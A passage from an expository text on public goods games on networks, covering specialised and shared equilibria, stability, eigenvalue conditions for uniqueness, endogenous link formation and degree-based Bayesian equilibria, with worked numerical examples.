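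On a bipartite network, strategic substitutes also make an equilibrium easy to reach, even if neighbours matter unequally or some links are one-way. Suppose everyone on one side starts by contributing, everyone on the other starts by free-riding, and players change one at a time. When someone on the first side stops, players on the other side have more reason to start, and when someone there starts, players on the first side have more reason to stop. Nobody ever reverses a change, so n players make at most n moves. In the line of five with k = 2, starting with players 2 and 4 contributing leads to the equilibrium with four contributors. Starting with players 1, 3 and 5 contributing is already the equilibrium with three.

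## When effort can be divided

With all-or-nothing contributions, the one-way ring of three has no pure equilibrium. If Ada, Ben and Cleo could each make half a contribution, it would have one. Each would have access to one contribution in total, half of it their own and half from the person before them, and nobody would want to change. The 2007 model of Bramoullé and Kranton lets players divide their effort like this, on networks with two-way links. Each player i chooses an effort e_i of any size from zero upwards and receives

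b(e_i + the sum of the neighbours' efforts) − c·e_i

The value function b is increasing and strictly concave, and every unit of effort costs c. The slope b′ gives the value of a little more effort, and it falls as the effort within reach grows. At the saturation level e*, it equals the cost, so b′(e*) = c. Below e*, a little more effort is worth more than it costs, and above e* it is worth less. A player's best response is therefore to fill whatever gap the neighbours leave:

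e_i = max(0, e* − the sum of the neighbours' efforts)

If b(y) = 2√y and c = 1, the slope of b is 1/√y, which equals 1 when y is 1, so e* is 1. A player whose neighbours give nothing gives 1 and has a payoff of 2 − 1 = 1. If the neighbours give 0.7, the player adds 0.3 and the payoff is 1.7. If they give 1.5, the player adds nothing and the payoff is 2√1.5, or about 2.45.

This best response changes continuously with the neighbours' efforts, whereas a binary choice jumps from one to zero. This continuity guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule that turns every list of efforts between 0 and e* into another such list leaves at least one list unchanged. If the rule is that everyone plays a best response, the unchanged list is an equilibrium. The argument also holds when links are one-way.

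### Giving everything, nothing or a share

In a specialised equilibrium, each player gives either e* or nothing. On a star with four leaves and e* = 1, either the hub gives 1 and the leaves give nothing, or each leaf gives 1 and the hub gives nothing. There are no other equilibria. If the hub gave some amount h between 0 and 1, each leaf would give 1 − h, and the hub would need to give 1 − 4(1 − h) to bring its total to 1. This equals h only if h is 1. Bramoullé and Kranton found that in many networks, as here, the only equilibria are specialised.

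As in the best-shot game, the possible sets of contributors in a specialised equilibrium are the maximal independent sets, because a player has no reason to contribute when a neighbour contributes e*. Unlike in the best-shot game, a second contribution still has some value, but less than it costs. Kundu (2021) extends the result to several goods whose values add up. The specialists in each good then form a maximal independent set, so a person may provide one good and free-ride on another.

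In other equilibria, players share the effort. On a ring of five, everyone can give one third. Each player then has access to 1, including their two neighbours' contributions, and gets a payoff of 2 − 1/3, or about 1.67. In a specialised equilibrium on the same ring, two players who are not neighbours give 1 each and get a payoff of 1. The free rider between them has access to 2 and gets 2.83, while the other two free riders have access to 1 and get 2.

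In other equilibria, only some players share the effort. Suppose the players on the ring are numbered from 1 to 5. If player 3 gives 1 and players 2 and 4 give nothing, players 5 and 1 can split one unit between them in any proportion. The ring therefore has infinitely many equilibria, and gradually shifting effort from player 5 to player 1 leads smoothly from one specialised equilibrium to another.

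### Which equilibria survive a small disturbance

Bramoullé and Kranton narrowed the set of equilibria by changing everyone's effort slightly and then letting all players repeatedly and simultaneously choose best responses. An equilibrium is stable if efforts return to it after any small enough disturbance. The stable equilibria are the specialised ones in which every free rider has at least two contributing neighbours.

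The star shows why the second contributor matters. Suppose the four leaves contribute and one of them slips to 0.9. The hub still has access to 3.9 and contributes nothing, so the leaf goes back to 1. If the hub is instead the only contributor, slips to 0.9, and the leaves respond first, each round of responses makes the slip four times larger. Each leaf adds 0.1, so the hub has access to 0.4 from them and cuts its effort to 0.6. The leaves then go up to 0.4 each, which is 1.6 in total, and the hub stops contributing.

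By this test, many networks have no stable equilibrium. Ada and Ben, linked only to each other, can split one unit of effort in any way. After a disturbance they may settle on a slightly different split, and nothing brings them back to the old one. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, argue that in such cases one should test the stability of the whole connected set of equilibria. They call a set stable if efforts that start close to it always return to it, though not necessarily to the same point. They also let players move gradually towards their best responses. If Ada and Ben both start at 0.6, they drift down together to 0.5, whereas jumping straight to their best responses at the same moment would make them alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 forever.

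Connected sets of this kind are typical. A network has a continuum of equilibria if two of its maximal independent sets have the same size and differ in only one member, because players can then shift effort smoothly from one set to the other. Bervoets and Faure searched for such pairs and found that at least four of the six connected networks of four people have a continuum, as do at least 99.5 percent of the 11.7 million connected networks of ten. These figures are minimums because some networks, such as the ring of six, have a continuum without such a pair.

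A connected set of equilibria is stable exactly when it contains at least one specialised equilibrium and every specialised equilibrium in it meets the following condition. Each contributor and the free riders whose only contributing neighbour is that contributor must all be linked to each other.

Suppose Ben is linked to Ada, Cleo and Dan, and Cleo and Dan are also linked to each other. The equilibrium in which only Ben contributes is unstable because Ada is not linked to Cleo or Dan. If Ben's effort slips from 1 to 0.9, Ada adds 0.1, and Cleo and Dan add another 0.1 between them. Ben now has access to 0.2 from the others, so he cuts his effort to 0.8, and his shortfall keeps doubling until he contributes nothing. In the other equilibria, Ada contributes 1, Cleo and Dan split one unit, and Ben contributes nothing. This set of equilibria is stable because Ben has access to 2 units, twice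 what he needs, and if Cleo does a little less, Dan makes up the difference.

Every network has at least one stable set, because a largest independent set always passes the test. If one of its members had two dependants who were not linked, replacing that member with those two would make the set larger, which is impossible. On the ring of five, all the specialised equilibria belong to one connected set, which is stable. The equilibrium in which everyone gives a third is separate from that set and unstable. On the ring of six, two opposite contributors fail the test, because the two dependants of each are not linked. Three alternating contributors pass, because every free rider has two of them as neighbours.

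Bervoets and Faure's result agrees with Bramoullé and Kranton's when an equilibrium is isolated, but differs for the many networks that seemed to have no stable outcome. In those networks, theory can often predict which groups will provide the good, but not how the members of a group will divide the work.

### The lowest-eigenvalue condition

So far a neighbour's effort has been worth as much as one's own. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2011), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, multiply the neighbours' efforts by a weight δ between 0 and 1. With e* set to 1, the best response becomes

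e_i = max(0, 1 − δ × the sum of the neighbours' efforts)

If δ is 0, everyone acts alone and gives 1, which is the only equilibrium. If δ is 1, the game is the original one, which has several equilibria on any network with a link. Bramoullé and colleagues show that the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique when δ is below a limit that depends only on the network's lowest eigenvalue.

Suppose each player has a number, not all of them zero, and replaces it with the sum of the neighbours' numbers. For some starting numbers, this multiplies every player's number by the same factor, which is called an eigenvalue. The lowest eigenvalue is the most negative. On a ring of four with starting numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, each player with 1 has two neighbours with −1 and gets −2, while each player with −1 gets 2, so the eigenvalue is −2. No eigenvalue of this ring can be lower, because nobody has more than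 two neighbours.

The equilibrium is unique if δ is less than 1 divided by the absolute value of the lowest eigenvalue. On the ring of four, the limit is 1/2. At δ = 0.4, everyone gives 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Suppose two opposite players each give 0.01 too much. The other two then have access to 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 more than before and cut their efforts by that amount. The first two then give only 0.0064 too much, and the disturbance dies out. At δ = 0.6, the same disturbance grows from 0.01 to 0.012 to 0.0144. Everyone giving 1/2.2 is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Efforts move towards one of two other equilibria, in which two opposite players give 1 and the other two, who have access to 1.2, give nothing.

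The general proof uses a potential function:

P(e) = Σ (e_i − ½e_i²) − δ Σ e_i·e_j

The first sum runs over players and the second over links. Each player's best response is the effort that maximizes P given the others' efforts. If all efforts are 0 or 1 and δ is 1, P is exactly the potential of the best-shot game. Below the limit, P is dome-shaped, and its single highest point is the only equilibrium. Above the limit, P curves upwards in at least one direction, and following that direction to higher values eventually reduces some player's effort to zero.

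Beyond the limit, at least one equilibrium has a free rider who gives nothing, and every stable equilibrium does. Such an equilibrium is stable if δ is below a new limit, calculated from the lowest eigenvalue of the network that remains when the free riders are removed, assuming that no free rider is exactly on the verge of contributing. In a random network of 20 people, Bramoullé and colleagues found three equilibria at δ = 0.35, two of them stable, and 31 at δ = 0.55, seven of them stable.

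Above the limit, a network may have several equilibria or only one. A star with three leaves has a limit of about 0.58, but for every δ from 1/3 up to, but not including, 1, its only equilibrium is one in which the leaves make enough effort that the hub makes none. When everyone has the same number of neighbours, the limit is exact, because equal effort by everyone is always an equilibrium and a second equilibrium appears when δ reaches the limit.

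Two networks of six people, each split into two groups of three, show what lowers the limit. In the first, everyone is linked only to the three people in the other group. In the second, everyone is linked to the other two members of their own group and to one person in the other group. Everyone has three neighbours in both networks, but the lowest eigenvalues are −3 and −2, so the limits on δ are 1/3 and 1/2. If one person in the first network does less, their three neighbours, who are not linked to each other, each make up the full difference. In the second, two of the three neighbours are linked and share the adjustment. In a fully linked group, the lowest eigenvalue is −1, and the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1.

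### Incomes and curved responses

The condition above depends on linear best responses, in which each extra unit of effort from the neighbours always reduces a player's own effort by δ. *On the private provision of public goods on networks* (Allouch, 2015) allows nonlinear responses. It adapts Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model, in which people give out of their income, so that each gift benefits only the giver and the giver's neighbours.

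A person in this model acts as if their income included the neighbours' gifts. They decide how much of the good they would want at that higher income, subtract what the neighbours provide and give the rest, or nothing if the neighbours provide enough. If a person would spend 60 cents of each extra dollar on the good, then when the neighbours give a dollar more, that person wants only 60 cents more of the good and gives 40 cents less. The share that would go to private consumption, here 0.4, corresponds to δ.

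Allouch assumes that the share of an extra dollar that a person spends on the good is strictly between 1 + 1/λ and 1, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue. The share may vary between people and with income within these bounds. He proves that there is then exactly one equilibrium and that it is stable under small disturbances. On the ring of four, people must spend more than half of each extra dollar on the good. In a fully linked group, λ is −1, so the share only has to be between 0 and 1. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian used this same condition, so their uniqueness result is a special case of Allouch's.

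Suppose four people on a ring have $90 each, and each wants to spend 60 percent of their income, counting their neighbours' gifts as income, on the public good. In the only equilibrium, each gives $30. Each person's two neighbours then give $60 in total, which brings that person's income to $150. They want $90 of the good, and get it from their neighbours' $60 and their own $30. If everyone wanted to spend only 40 percent, each giving about $16 would be an equilibrium, but so would two opposite people giving $36 each and the others giving nothing. The free riders would have access to $72 of the good and want only $64.80.

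Allouch's proof compares two supposed equilibria and derives a contradiction, so it does not need a potential function. He also uses the model to study what happens when a government moves income from one person to another.

### Rising costs and one-way links

In Bramoullé and Kranton's model, every hour of effort has the same cost. *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs* (Cheng, Deng and Ma, 2025) gives Wikipedia articles as an example of rising costs, since adding basic facts is easy but later improvements require specialist knowledge. In its model, each player chooses an effort between a fixed minimum and maximum. Value is an increasing, concave function of a weighted sum of efforts, and cost is an increasing, convex function of the player's own effort. Both functions are smooth and can differ between players. The weights can be any size, can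 differ between the two directions of a link, and can be negative when one player's effort harms another.

A pure equilibrium always exists under these assumptions, but it may not be unique. Cheng and colleagues give three conditions, each sufficient for uniqueness. The first requires the effects between players to be small compared with how sharply each player's own payoff curves, so that players almost act alone. The second is the opposite case, in which everyone's effort matters nearly equally to everyone and all players value the good in nearly the same way. The third requires value to curve strongly compared with cost, and the table of weights to be close to a symmetric one whose eigenvalues are all positive. If links are two-way and all have weight δ, the table's eigenvalues are all positive exactly when δ is below the limit that Bramoullé and colleagues found.

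Rising costs can change who contributes even in the smallest network. If the value is still 2√y but an effort of e costs e²/2, the next bit of effort costs e per unit. A person alone still gives 1, but Ada and Ben can no longer divide the work as they like. Both have access to the same total, so a little more effort is worth the same to both, and each gives effort until it costs that much. They therefore give equal amounts, about 0.79 each. Nobody free-rides completely on any network, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing.

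Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, keep the constant cost and the shared concave value function but allow one-way links, all of equal weight. An equilibrium always exists, but a specialised one may not. On the one-way ring of three, the only equilibrium has everyone giving e*/2. In a specialised equilibrium, no contributor receives from another, and every free rider receives from at least one contributor. Graph theorists call such a set of contributors a kernel.

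A kernel exists whenever no one-way route returns to its starting point after an odd number of steps. Huang and colleagues also draw on a 1990 theorem about large random networks. If each possible one-way link is present with the same fixed probability, the chance that a specialised equilibrium exists approaches 1 as the network grows. Making some one-way links two-way preserves every specialised equilibrium, because the contributors still receive nothing from each other and the free riders receive at least as much as before. On the ring of three, if Ben's effort reached Ada as well as Cleo, Ben could give e* and the other two could give nothing.

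Huang and colleagues prove that only specialised equilibria can be stable when everyone jumps to a best response at the same time. The result depends on the jumps. If Ada gives 0.1 too much on the one-way ring, Ben then gives 0.1 too little, Cleo 0.1 too much and Ada 0.1 too little, and the disturbance continues around the ring forever. If all three adjust gradually, the disturbance dies out and each returns to e*/2.

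### How fast efforts settle

Misiak and Dziubiński measure how long adjustment takes when one randomly chosen player at a time moves to a best response. They use the straight-line responses of Bramoullé and colleagues, with two-way links of equal weight, efforts between 0 and 1 and a common δ. The same eigenvalue limit on the contributors determines whether an equilibrium is stable. With n players, close to a stable equilibrium, each move in the long run reduces the remaining distance by a fraction of about (1 − δ|λ|)/n, where λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the network linking the contributors.

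On the ring of four, the distance shrinks by 5 percent per move at δ = 0.4, so it halves in about 14 moves. At δ = 0.49, just below the limit, it shrinks by 0.5 percent per move and halves in about 138.

Players can also spend a long time approaching something that is not an equilibrium. Suppose five people stand in a line, δ is 0.99 and the middle person gives nothing. The pairs on either side slowly settle towards about 0.5025 each. While they are adjusting, the middle person may have access to more than 1 and keep giving nothing. Once the pairs have nearly settled, the middle person has access to only 0.995 and starts contributing. The pairs then break up, and the first, third and fifth people end up giving 1. Misiak and Dziubiński observed slow convergence of this kind in about 21 percent of 10,000 simulated runs. They warn that anyone who stops a simulation too early can mistake the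 temporary arrangement for an equilibrium.

The eigenvalues alone do not determine the speed of adjustment. A star with four leaves has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four plus one person without links, and both have a limit of 1/2. Near that limit, adjustment slows down sharply on the ring but not on the star, where the hub has already stopped contributing and the leaves do not affect each other.

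### Divisible and all-or-nothing effort

Specialised equilibria correspond only to k = 1, because one contributor's full effort saturates a neighbour. Larger saturation numbers arise if nobody can give that much alone. Suppose e* is 1 and nobody can give more than 1/3. If a player has at most two neighbours who give the maximum and the rest give nothing, the remaining gap is at least 1/3, so the player gives the maximum too. A player with three or more neighbours who give the maximum gives nothing. Any equilibrium of the binary game with k = 3 is therefore also an equilibrium here, and Favaron's theorem guarantees that one exists on every network.

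The match is exact because three maximum efforts add up to exactly e*. If the maximum is 0.4, two members of a fully linked group can give 0.4 each and a third can add the missing 0.2. If each person had to choose between 0.4 and nothing, the third would give 0.4, because with a value of 2√y this would raise their value by 0.402, slightly more than the effort given. The group would then contribute 1.2, more than the saturation level.

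Divisible effort also lets people in identical positions behave identically without randomising. If everyone has d neighbours, everyone can give e*/(1 + d). When neighbours' efforts count fully, however, a small disturbance to this equal sharing can push some people's effort towards zero on any connected network where not everyone is linked to everyone else. Even where everyone is linked, the shares may become unequal.

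In the binary game with two-way links, players who move one at a time reach an exact equilibrium after a limited number of moves. With divisible effort, they may only approach an equilibrium without reaching it, and near the eigenvalue limit, the time needed to get within a given distance of it has no upper bound.

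## How links, density and position change who contributes

When everyone has d neighbours and k is between 1 and d, the earlier count of links between contributors and free riders limits the share s of people who contribute in equilibrium:

k/(d + k) ≤ s ≤ d/(2d − k + 1)

On the ring of six with k = 2, this allows three or four contributors. The table shows how the limits change as density rises when k = 3.

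| Neighbours per player | Lower limit on contributors | Upper limit on contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 33% | 60% |
| 12 | 20% | 55% |
| 27 | 10% | 52% |

Adding links reduces both limits, but the lower limit approaches zero while the upper limit never falls below one half. Density alone gives a fair idea of how many people contribute in a sparse network, but the arrangement of the links matters much more in a dense one.

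Suppose 220 people have ten neighbours each and k is 3. If they form 20 separate groups of 11, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else in it, three people in each group contribute, for a total of 60. If they instead form 11 groups of 20, each split into two sides of ten, with everyone linked to all ten people on the other side and nobody on their own, the total is 110. People on the same side have the same neighbours, so they all make the same choice, and one side of each group contributes. Each free rider has ten contributing neighbours, although three would be enough to keep them from contributing. The contributors have no reason to cut back, because none of them benefits from the others' contributions.

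### One new link

In the best-shot game on two separate stars with three leaves each, the equilibrium with the highest total payoff has the two hubs contributing and the six leaves free-riding. If the hubs become linked, each has access to the other's contribution, so one of them stops. That hub's three leaves then have no contributing neighbour and start contributing, which makes four contributors. The separate stars also had equilibria with four and six contributors, and both remain after the link is added, so four is the new minimum. If access to a contribution is worth 1 and further contributions add nothing, the highest total payoff in equilibrium falls from 8 − 2c to 8 − 4c.

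The same link can also raise the total payoff, depending on who was already contributing. With g(m) = 10(1 − 0.5^m) and a cost of 3, k is still 1, but a second contribution has some value. The link lowers the total payoff in the best equilibrium from 34 to about 32.4. But if one hub and the other hub's three leaves were already contributing, the link changes nobody's choice and gives the free-riding hub access to one more contribution, so the total rises from about 31.8 to 32.4.

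In Bramoullé and Kranton's model with divisible effort, a new link gives people access to more of the good but weakens their incentive to provide it, so welfare can be higher when some links are missing.

In the best-shot game, a new link cannot raise the number of contributors in the largest equilibrium, because any independent set in the new network was already independent in the old one. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that when players are identical and effort is divisible, adding links also never raises the highest total effort in equilibrium. This follows because the potential equals half the total effort at any equilibrium, and a new link cannot raise the potential of a given list of efforts.

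Adding a link can raise or lower the lowest total. Linking the two hubs raises the smallest number of contributors from two to four, whereas linking two people with no neighbours lowers it from two to one.

When k is larger, a new link can raise even the largest number of contributors in any equilibrium. Suppose k is 3 and Ben's only neighbours are Ada and Cleo, who each have two other friends with no further links. Ben and the four friends have fewer than three neighbours, so they always contribute, and Ada and Cleo free-ride. Dan, who has no links, also contributes, which makes six contributors. If Ben and Dan become linked, Ben has three neighbours and can free-ride if all of them contribute. This creates a second equilibrium with seven contributors, in which Ada and Cleo contribute and Ben does not.

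### When well-connected players free-ride

Having more neighbours usually makes free riding easier. Suppose two unlinked players have the same k, and every neighbour of the first is also a neighbour of the second. The second player then has at least as many contributing neighbours as the first, so the second contributes only if the first does too.

Bramoullé and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for divisible effort when a neighbour's effort counts for less than one's own (δ below 1). If one player's neighbours include all of another's, the better-connected player gives no more than the other. This also holds when the two are linked to each other, so the hub of a star never gives more than a leaf.

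Well-connected players can be the sole contributors only if they give enough to saturate everyone else. Allouch (2017), in *Aggregation in Networks*, works out the equilibria for five people, two of whom are each linked to all of the other three. There are no other links, and a person alone would give 1. When δ is 0.2, the two better-connected people give about 0.53 each and the other three about 0.79 each. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the three give 1 each and the two free-ride. Above 1/2, this is still an equilibrium, but there is another in which the two give 1 each and the three free-ride, because the two together provide each of the three with 2δ, which is more than 1.

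In the binary game, k plays a similar role. If k is 2 on this network, either the two better-connected players contribute or the other three do. If k is 3, the three always contribute because they have only two neighbours each, and the better-connected two free-ride. In general, a set of hubs can contribute while everyone else free-rides only if each non-hub is linked to at least k hubs. Each hub can also be linked to at most k − 1 other hubs, or it would want to stop contributing. Both conditions hold if there are k hubs, all linked to each other and to everyone else.

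All-or-nothing choices make it easier for the hub of a star network to be the only contributor. Suppose a neighbour's contribution counts for 90 percent of one's own. If effort is divisible, each leaf makes up the missing tenth, and with several leaves the hub then reduces its own contribution to zero. In the binary game with g(m) = 10(1 − 0.5^m) and a cost of 3, contributing would bring a leaf only about 2.7 in extra benefit, less than the cost, so the leaves free-ride and the hub keeps contributing.

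Some network positions make it impossible for everyone to contribute. Suppose effort is divisible, δ is 1, and one person is linked to everybody else, but some of the others are not linked to each other. If everyone gave something, total effort would have to equal the saturation level e*, because the well-connected person has access to all of it. Anyone with a missing link would then have access to less than e* and would want to give more, so at least one person must free-ride. Allouch shows that the same problem arises within any group whose members all have the same neighbours outside the group.

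### When one player's needs change

Bervoets and Makihara, in *Public Goods in Networks: Comparative Statics Results*, study how a change in one player affects everyone's contributions. Effort is divisible and best responses are linear. Each player's need is the effort they would give alone. This need may rise because the player becomes richer, values the good more or finds it cheaper to provide. Links can differ in weight, and the same link can have a different weight in each direction.

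Bervoets and Makihara prove that a player whose needs rise gives more if the network guarantees a unique equilibrium whatever the players' needs are. For two-way links of equal weight, this requirement is the lowest-eigenvalue condition. Without the guarantee, the player may end up giving less, because the neighbours' responses feed back to the player through the network.

The effect on total contributions depends on a score for each player:

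s_i = 1 − Σ w_ji·s_j

The sum runs over the players j who contribute or are exactly on the verge of doing so, and w_ji is how much a unit of i's effort counts for j. One more unit from player i adds 1 to the total directly, but it also lowers what each of these neighbours needs to provide, and s_j gives the effect of that on the total. Raising i's needs by β changes the total by β·s_i, provided that i contributes both before and after the change and nobody else switches between contributing and free-riding.

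Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are in a line with Ben in the middle, δ is 0.6 and everyone has a need of 1. Ada and Cleo give 1 each, and Ben gives nothing because he already has access to 1.2 through them. Ada's and Cleo's scores are 1, since their only neighbour does not contribute. Ben's score is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. If Ada's need rises to 1.1, she gives 1.1 and the total rises from 2 to 2.1. If Ben's need rises to 1.3 instead, he starts giving about 0.36, but Ada and Cleo each cut their effort to about 0.79. The total falls to about 1.93, even though there are now three contributors.

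With identical players and two-way links, contributors always have positive scores, and free riders who have access to more than they need always have negative ones. So if a policymaker gets one of these free riders to contribute, total contributions fall, as long as no contributor stops completely. They fall because the free rider's neighbours, who contribute a lot, cut back.

Bervoets and Makihara also identify neutral players, whose score is zero. If δ is 0.5 in the line of three, Ben's score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. When his need rises to 1.1, he gives 0.2 and the other two give 0.9 each. All three contributions change, but the total is still 2.

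When players have different needs, even a contributor can have a negative score. In a six-person example from Bervoets and Makihara, raising a contributor's need from 0.65 to 0.66 lowers the total from 1.6 to 1.58. This cannot happen in a fully linked group, whether or not its members' needs differ, because no score there is negative. Conclusions about fully linked groups may therefore be wrong for other networks.

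If the change causes some players to start or stop contributing, their scores matter too. The total does not fall if the player whose needs rose and everyone who switched all have scores of zero or more, and it does not rise if they all have scores of zero or less. If the signs are mixed, one has to calculate the new equilibrium.

The scores also show what a new link does. A link lets each person benefit from the other's effort, which has the same effect as lowering both people's needs. If players 1 and 2 become linked and nobody switches roles, the total changes by

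−(w_12·e_2·s_1 + w_21·e_1·s_2)

where the efforts are those before the link and the scores are those after it. If both players contribute and have positive scores, the total falls. If their scores are negative, it rises. In another six-person example, adding a weak link between two such contributors raises the total from 6 to 6.15. When a seventh person joins the same network instead, the original six increase their combined effort to about 6.24, although in a fully linked group they would have cut back.

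### When players choose their links

People can often choose whose contributions to benefit from, for instance by deciding whom to ask for advice. Galeotti and Goyal (2010), in *The Law of the Few*, start by observing that most people get most of their information from a small minority, who otherwise differ little from everyone else. In an online Java programming forum, for example, about 55 percent of the 13,739 users only asked questions. Galeotti and Goyal ask whether such a division could arise among identical people.

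In their model, each player chooses how much information to gather and whom to link to. The player who forms a link pays ℓ for it, and both players can then use each other's information. Players can gather any amount of information at a cost of c per unit, and the saturation level is again e*. If ℓ is more than c·e*, a link costs more than gathering e* oneself, so nobody forms links and everyone gathers e*.

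If links cost less than that, every strict equilibrium, in which any player who changed their own choices would be worse off, has a few hubs that are all linked to each other and together provide e*. Everyone else links to every hub and provides nothing. If it is worthwhile for one contributor to link to another for information, it is worthwhile for the rest too, so all contributors must be linked. Each then has access to everything provided, so the total must be e*.

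Paying ℓ for a link to a hub is worthwhile only if the hub provides more than ℓ/c, because otherwise it would cost less to gather the same information oneself. This limits the number of hubs to about c·e*/ℓ, no matter how many people there are. For example, with a value of 2√y, an effort cost of 1 and a link price of 0.4, e* is 1 and there can be at most two hubs. If there is one hub, it contributes 1 and gets a payoff of 1, while everyone else contributes nothing, pays for one link and gets 1.6.

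If everyone is identical, this model does not determine who becomes a hub, but a tiny difference between people can determine this. Galeotti and Goyal show that if one person has a slightly lower cost of effort and the cost of linking is low enough, that person is the only hub in every strict equilibrium. Everyone else links to the hub and contributes the same small amount, which shrinks to zero as the cost advantage disappears. The person with the lower cost wants slightly more information than the others, so several hubs who were all linked to one another could not all have exactly the amount they want.

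In a 2008 version of the paper, Galeotti and Goyal also analyse the best-shot game. If a link costs less than a contribution, every equilibrium is a star in which the hub contributes and each leaf pays for its own link. On a fixed star with several leaves, there is also an equilibrium in which only the leaves contribute. This is not stable when players can choose their links, because a contributing leaf could pay for a link to another contributing leaf and stop contributing.

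The two-star example also has a different outcome when players can choose their links. One hub can link to the other and stop contributing, and its leaves can move their links to the remaining contributor at no extra cost. One contributor is then enough for all eight people, whereas the number of contributors rose from two to four when the link between the hubs was imposed and all the other links were fixed.

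Galeotti and Goyal also consider information that passes along chains of links without loss. A person who gathers none can then become a hub by connecting the people who gather it with everyone else.

### Who provides when players differ

*Public Goods in Endogenous Networks* (Kinateder and Merlino, 2017) extends the model to players who all differ in either their cost of effort or how much they value the good. Low costs and high valuations both raise what a player would provide alone, but they have opposite effects on how much the player wants links. Players with high costs save the most by relying on others. If costs are equal, players who value the good highly gain the most from access to more of it.

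When people's costs of providing the good differ, the most efficient providers may not link to each other. In one of Kinateder and Merlino's examples, two people with costs of about 0.6 provide about 0.54 each, and six people with costs of about 0.83 provide between 0.36 and 0.38 each. Suppose a link costs 0.4. Linking to one of the efficient providers saves a high-cost person about 0.83 × 0.54 = 0.45 in effort, which is more than the link costs. The same link would save the other efficient provider only about 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.32. The six high-cost people therefore link to both efficient providers, but those two do not link to each other.

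The contributors in a strict equilibrium form layers. Contributors in the same layer are not linked to each other, but are linked to all the contributors in other layers. Lower-cost people always provide more, and they belong to smaller layers.

When people value the good differently, those who value it most form a linked core, and those who value it less have fewer links. However, a person's contribution cannot be inferred from their valuation or number of links alone. In an example with eight people, the person with the fifth-highest valuation links to the top two providers and gives only 0.3. The person with the sixth-highest valuation links to only one of them and gives 0.95 to make up for lacking access to the other.

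Who benefits most from the network also depends on whether people differ in their costs of providing the good or in how much they value it. In large populations, most people receive no links from others. When costs differ, the least efficient providers gain most from forming links, so the network reduces inequality among most people. When valuations differ, the people who value the good most gain most from forming links, and inequality increases.

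In *Local public goods with weighted link formation*, Kinateder and Merlino (2022) also let players choose how strong their links are. Each contributor then either belongs to a core whose members are all linked to each other or links to everyone in that core. Players' characteristics are also more closely tied to their contributions and their positions in the network.

People who spend money on links have less left to contribute. In Kinateder and Merlino's *Free Riding in Networks* (2021), each person divides a budget between private consumption, a public good and links, and only the person who pays for a link benefits from it. Large contributors link to each other, and others link to them. If links are free and everyone has the same preferences, the richest people contribute, as in the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. If links are expensive enough, poorer people can be the larger contributors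 and can even end up better off than richer people.

In large populations, the effect on inequality depends on how unequal people were at the start. If their budgets are similar, they can afford the same links and have access to the same contributions, which narrows the differences between them. If budgets are very unequal, the rich can afford more links and free-ride on more people.

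## When players know only how many neighbours they have

In the games so far, every player knows the whole network. But people deciding in autumn whether to get a flu vaccine usually know only roughly how many others they will meet over the winter, not who those people will be or how many contacts each will have. Galeotti and colleagues designed their model for decisions of this kind. It usually has far fewer equilibria than the game with full knowledge, and a player's choice is closely tied to their degree.

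### What players know and believe

Each player knows their own degree and assigns a probability to each possible degree of each neighbour. In the simplest version, these probabilities are the same for every neighbour and do not depend on the player's own degree. This is approximately true in a very large network whose links form at random.

On average, people's neighbours have more links than people in general do, because somebody with four links turns up among people's neighbours four times as often as somebody with one link. The sociologist Scott Feld pointed out this "friendship paradox" in 1991. *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (Jackson, 2016) illustrates it with 135 households in an Indian village, whose neighbours had over 40 percent more links than the average household.

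A strategy in this model gives a probability of contributing for each degree. In a symmetric Bayesian equilibrium, everyone uses the same strategy, and it is a best response at every degree, given the players' beliefs. This symmetry is a mild restriction in a large population, because players with the same degree face the same odds and would choose differently only if they were indifferent.

### The degree cut-off

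Let p be the probability that a neighbour contributes. A player with degree d contributes if the expected marginal gain exceeds the cost:

Σ C(d, m) · p^m · (1−p)^(d−m) · Δg(m) > c

The sum weights each marginal gain by its probability, as it does for randomised choices in a fully linked group, but m now ranges from 0 to d.

Suppose the player has one more neighbour, who contributes with probability p. If this neighbour does nothing, the player's payoffs don't change, because a link to somebody who does nothing is worth the same as no link. If the neighbour contributes, the marginal gain changes from Δg(m) to Δg(m + 1), which is no larger when value is concave. An extra neighbour can therefore lower the expected marginal gain but not raise it.

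Every symmetric equilibrium therefore has a cut-off degree. Players with fewer neighbours than the cut-off contribute, those with more neighbours free-ride, and those at the cut-off may contribute, free-ride or randomise. The cut-off must be consistent with p, the probability that a neighbour has a degree at which players contribute.

In a best-shot game with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.2, a contribution adds value only if no neighbour contributes. The expected marginal gain for a player with d links is therefore (1 − p)^d, where p is the probability that each neighbour contributes. If a neighbour is equally likely to have one, two, three or four links, and only players with one or two links contribute, p is 0.5. The expected gain is then 0.5 with one link, 0.25 with two, 0.125 with three and 0.0625 with four, so contributing is worth the cost only for players with one or two links.

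| Degree | Share of neighbours | Share of population | Chance that no neighbour contributes | Choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 48% | 0.5 | contributes | 0.8 |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 0.25 | contributes | 0.8 |
| 3 | 25% | 16% | 0.125 | free-rides | 0.875 |
| 4 | 25% | 12% | 0.0625 | free-rides | 0.94 |

No other cut-off works. If only players with one link contributed, p would be 0.25. Players with two links would then have no contributing neighbour with probability 0.56, so they would contribute too. If players with three links also contributed, p would be 0.75 and their chance of having no contributing neighbour would be below 0.02, so they would stop.

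At some costs, players at the cut-off have to randomise. When c is 0.3, players with two links would free-ride if all the others with two links contributed, and would contribute if none did. In equilibrium they contribute with probability 0.81, which makes (1 − p)², the chance that neither neighbour contributes, equal to c.

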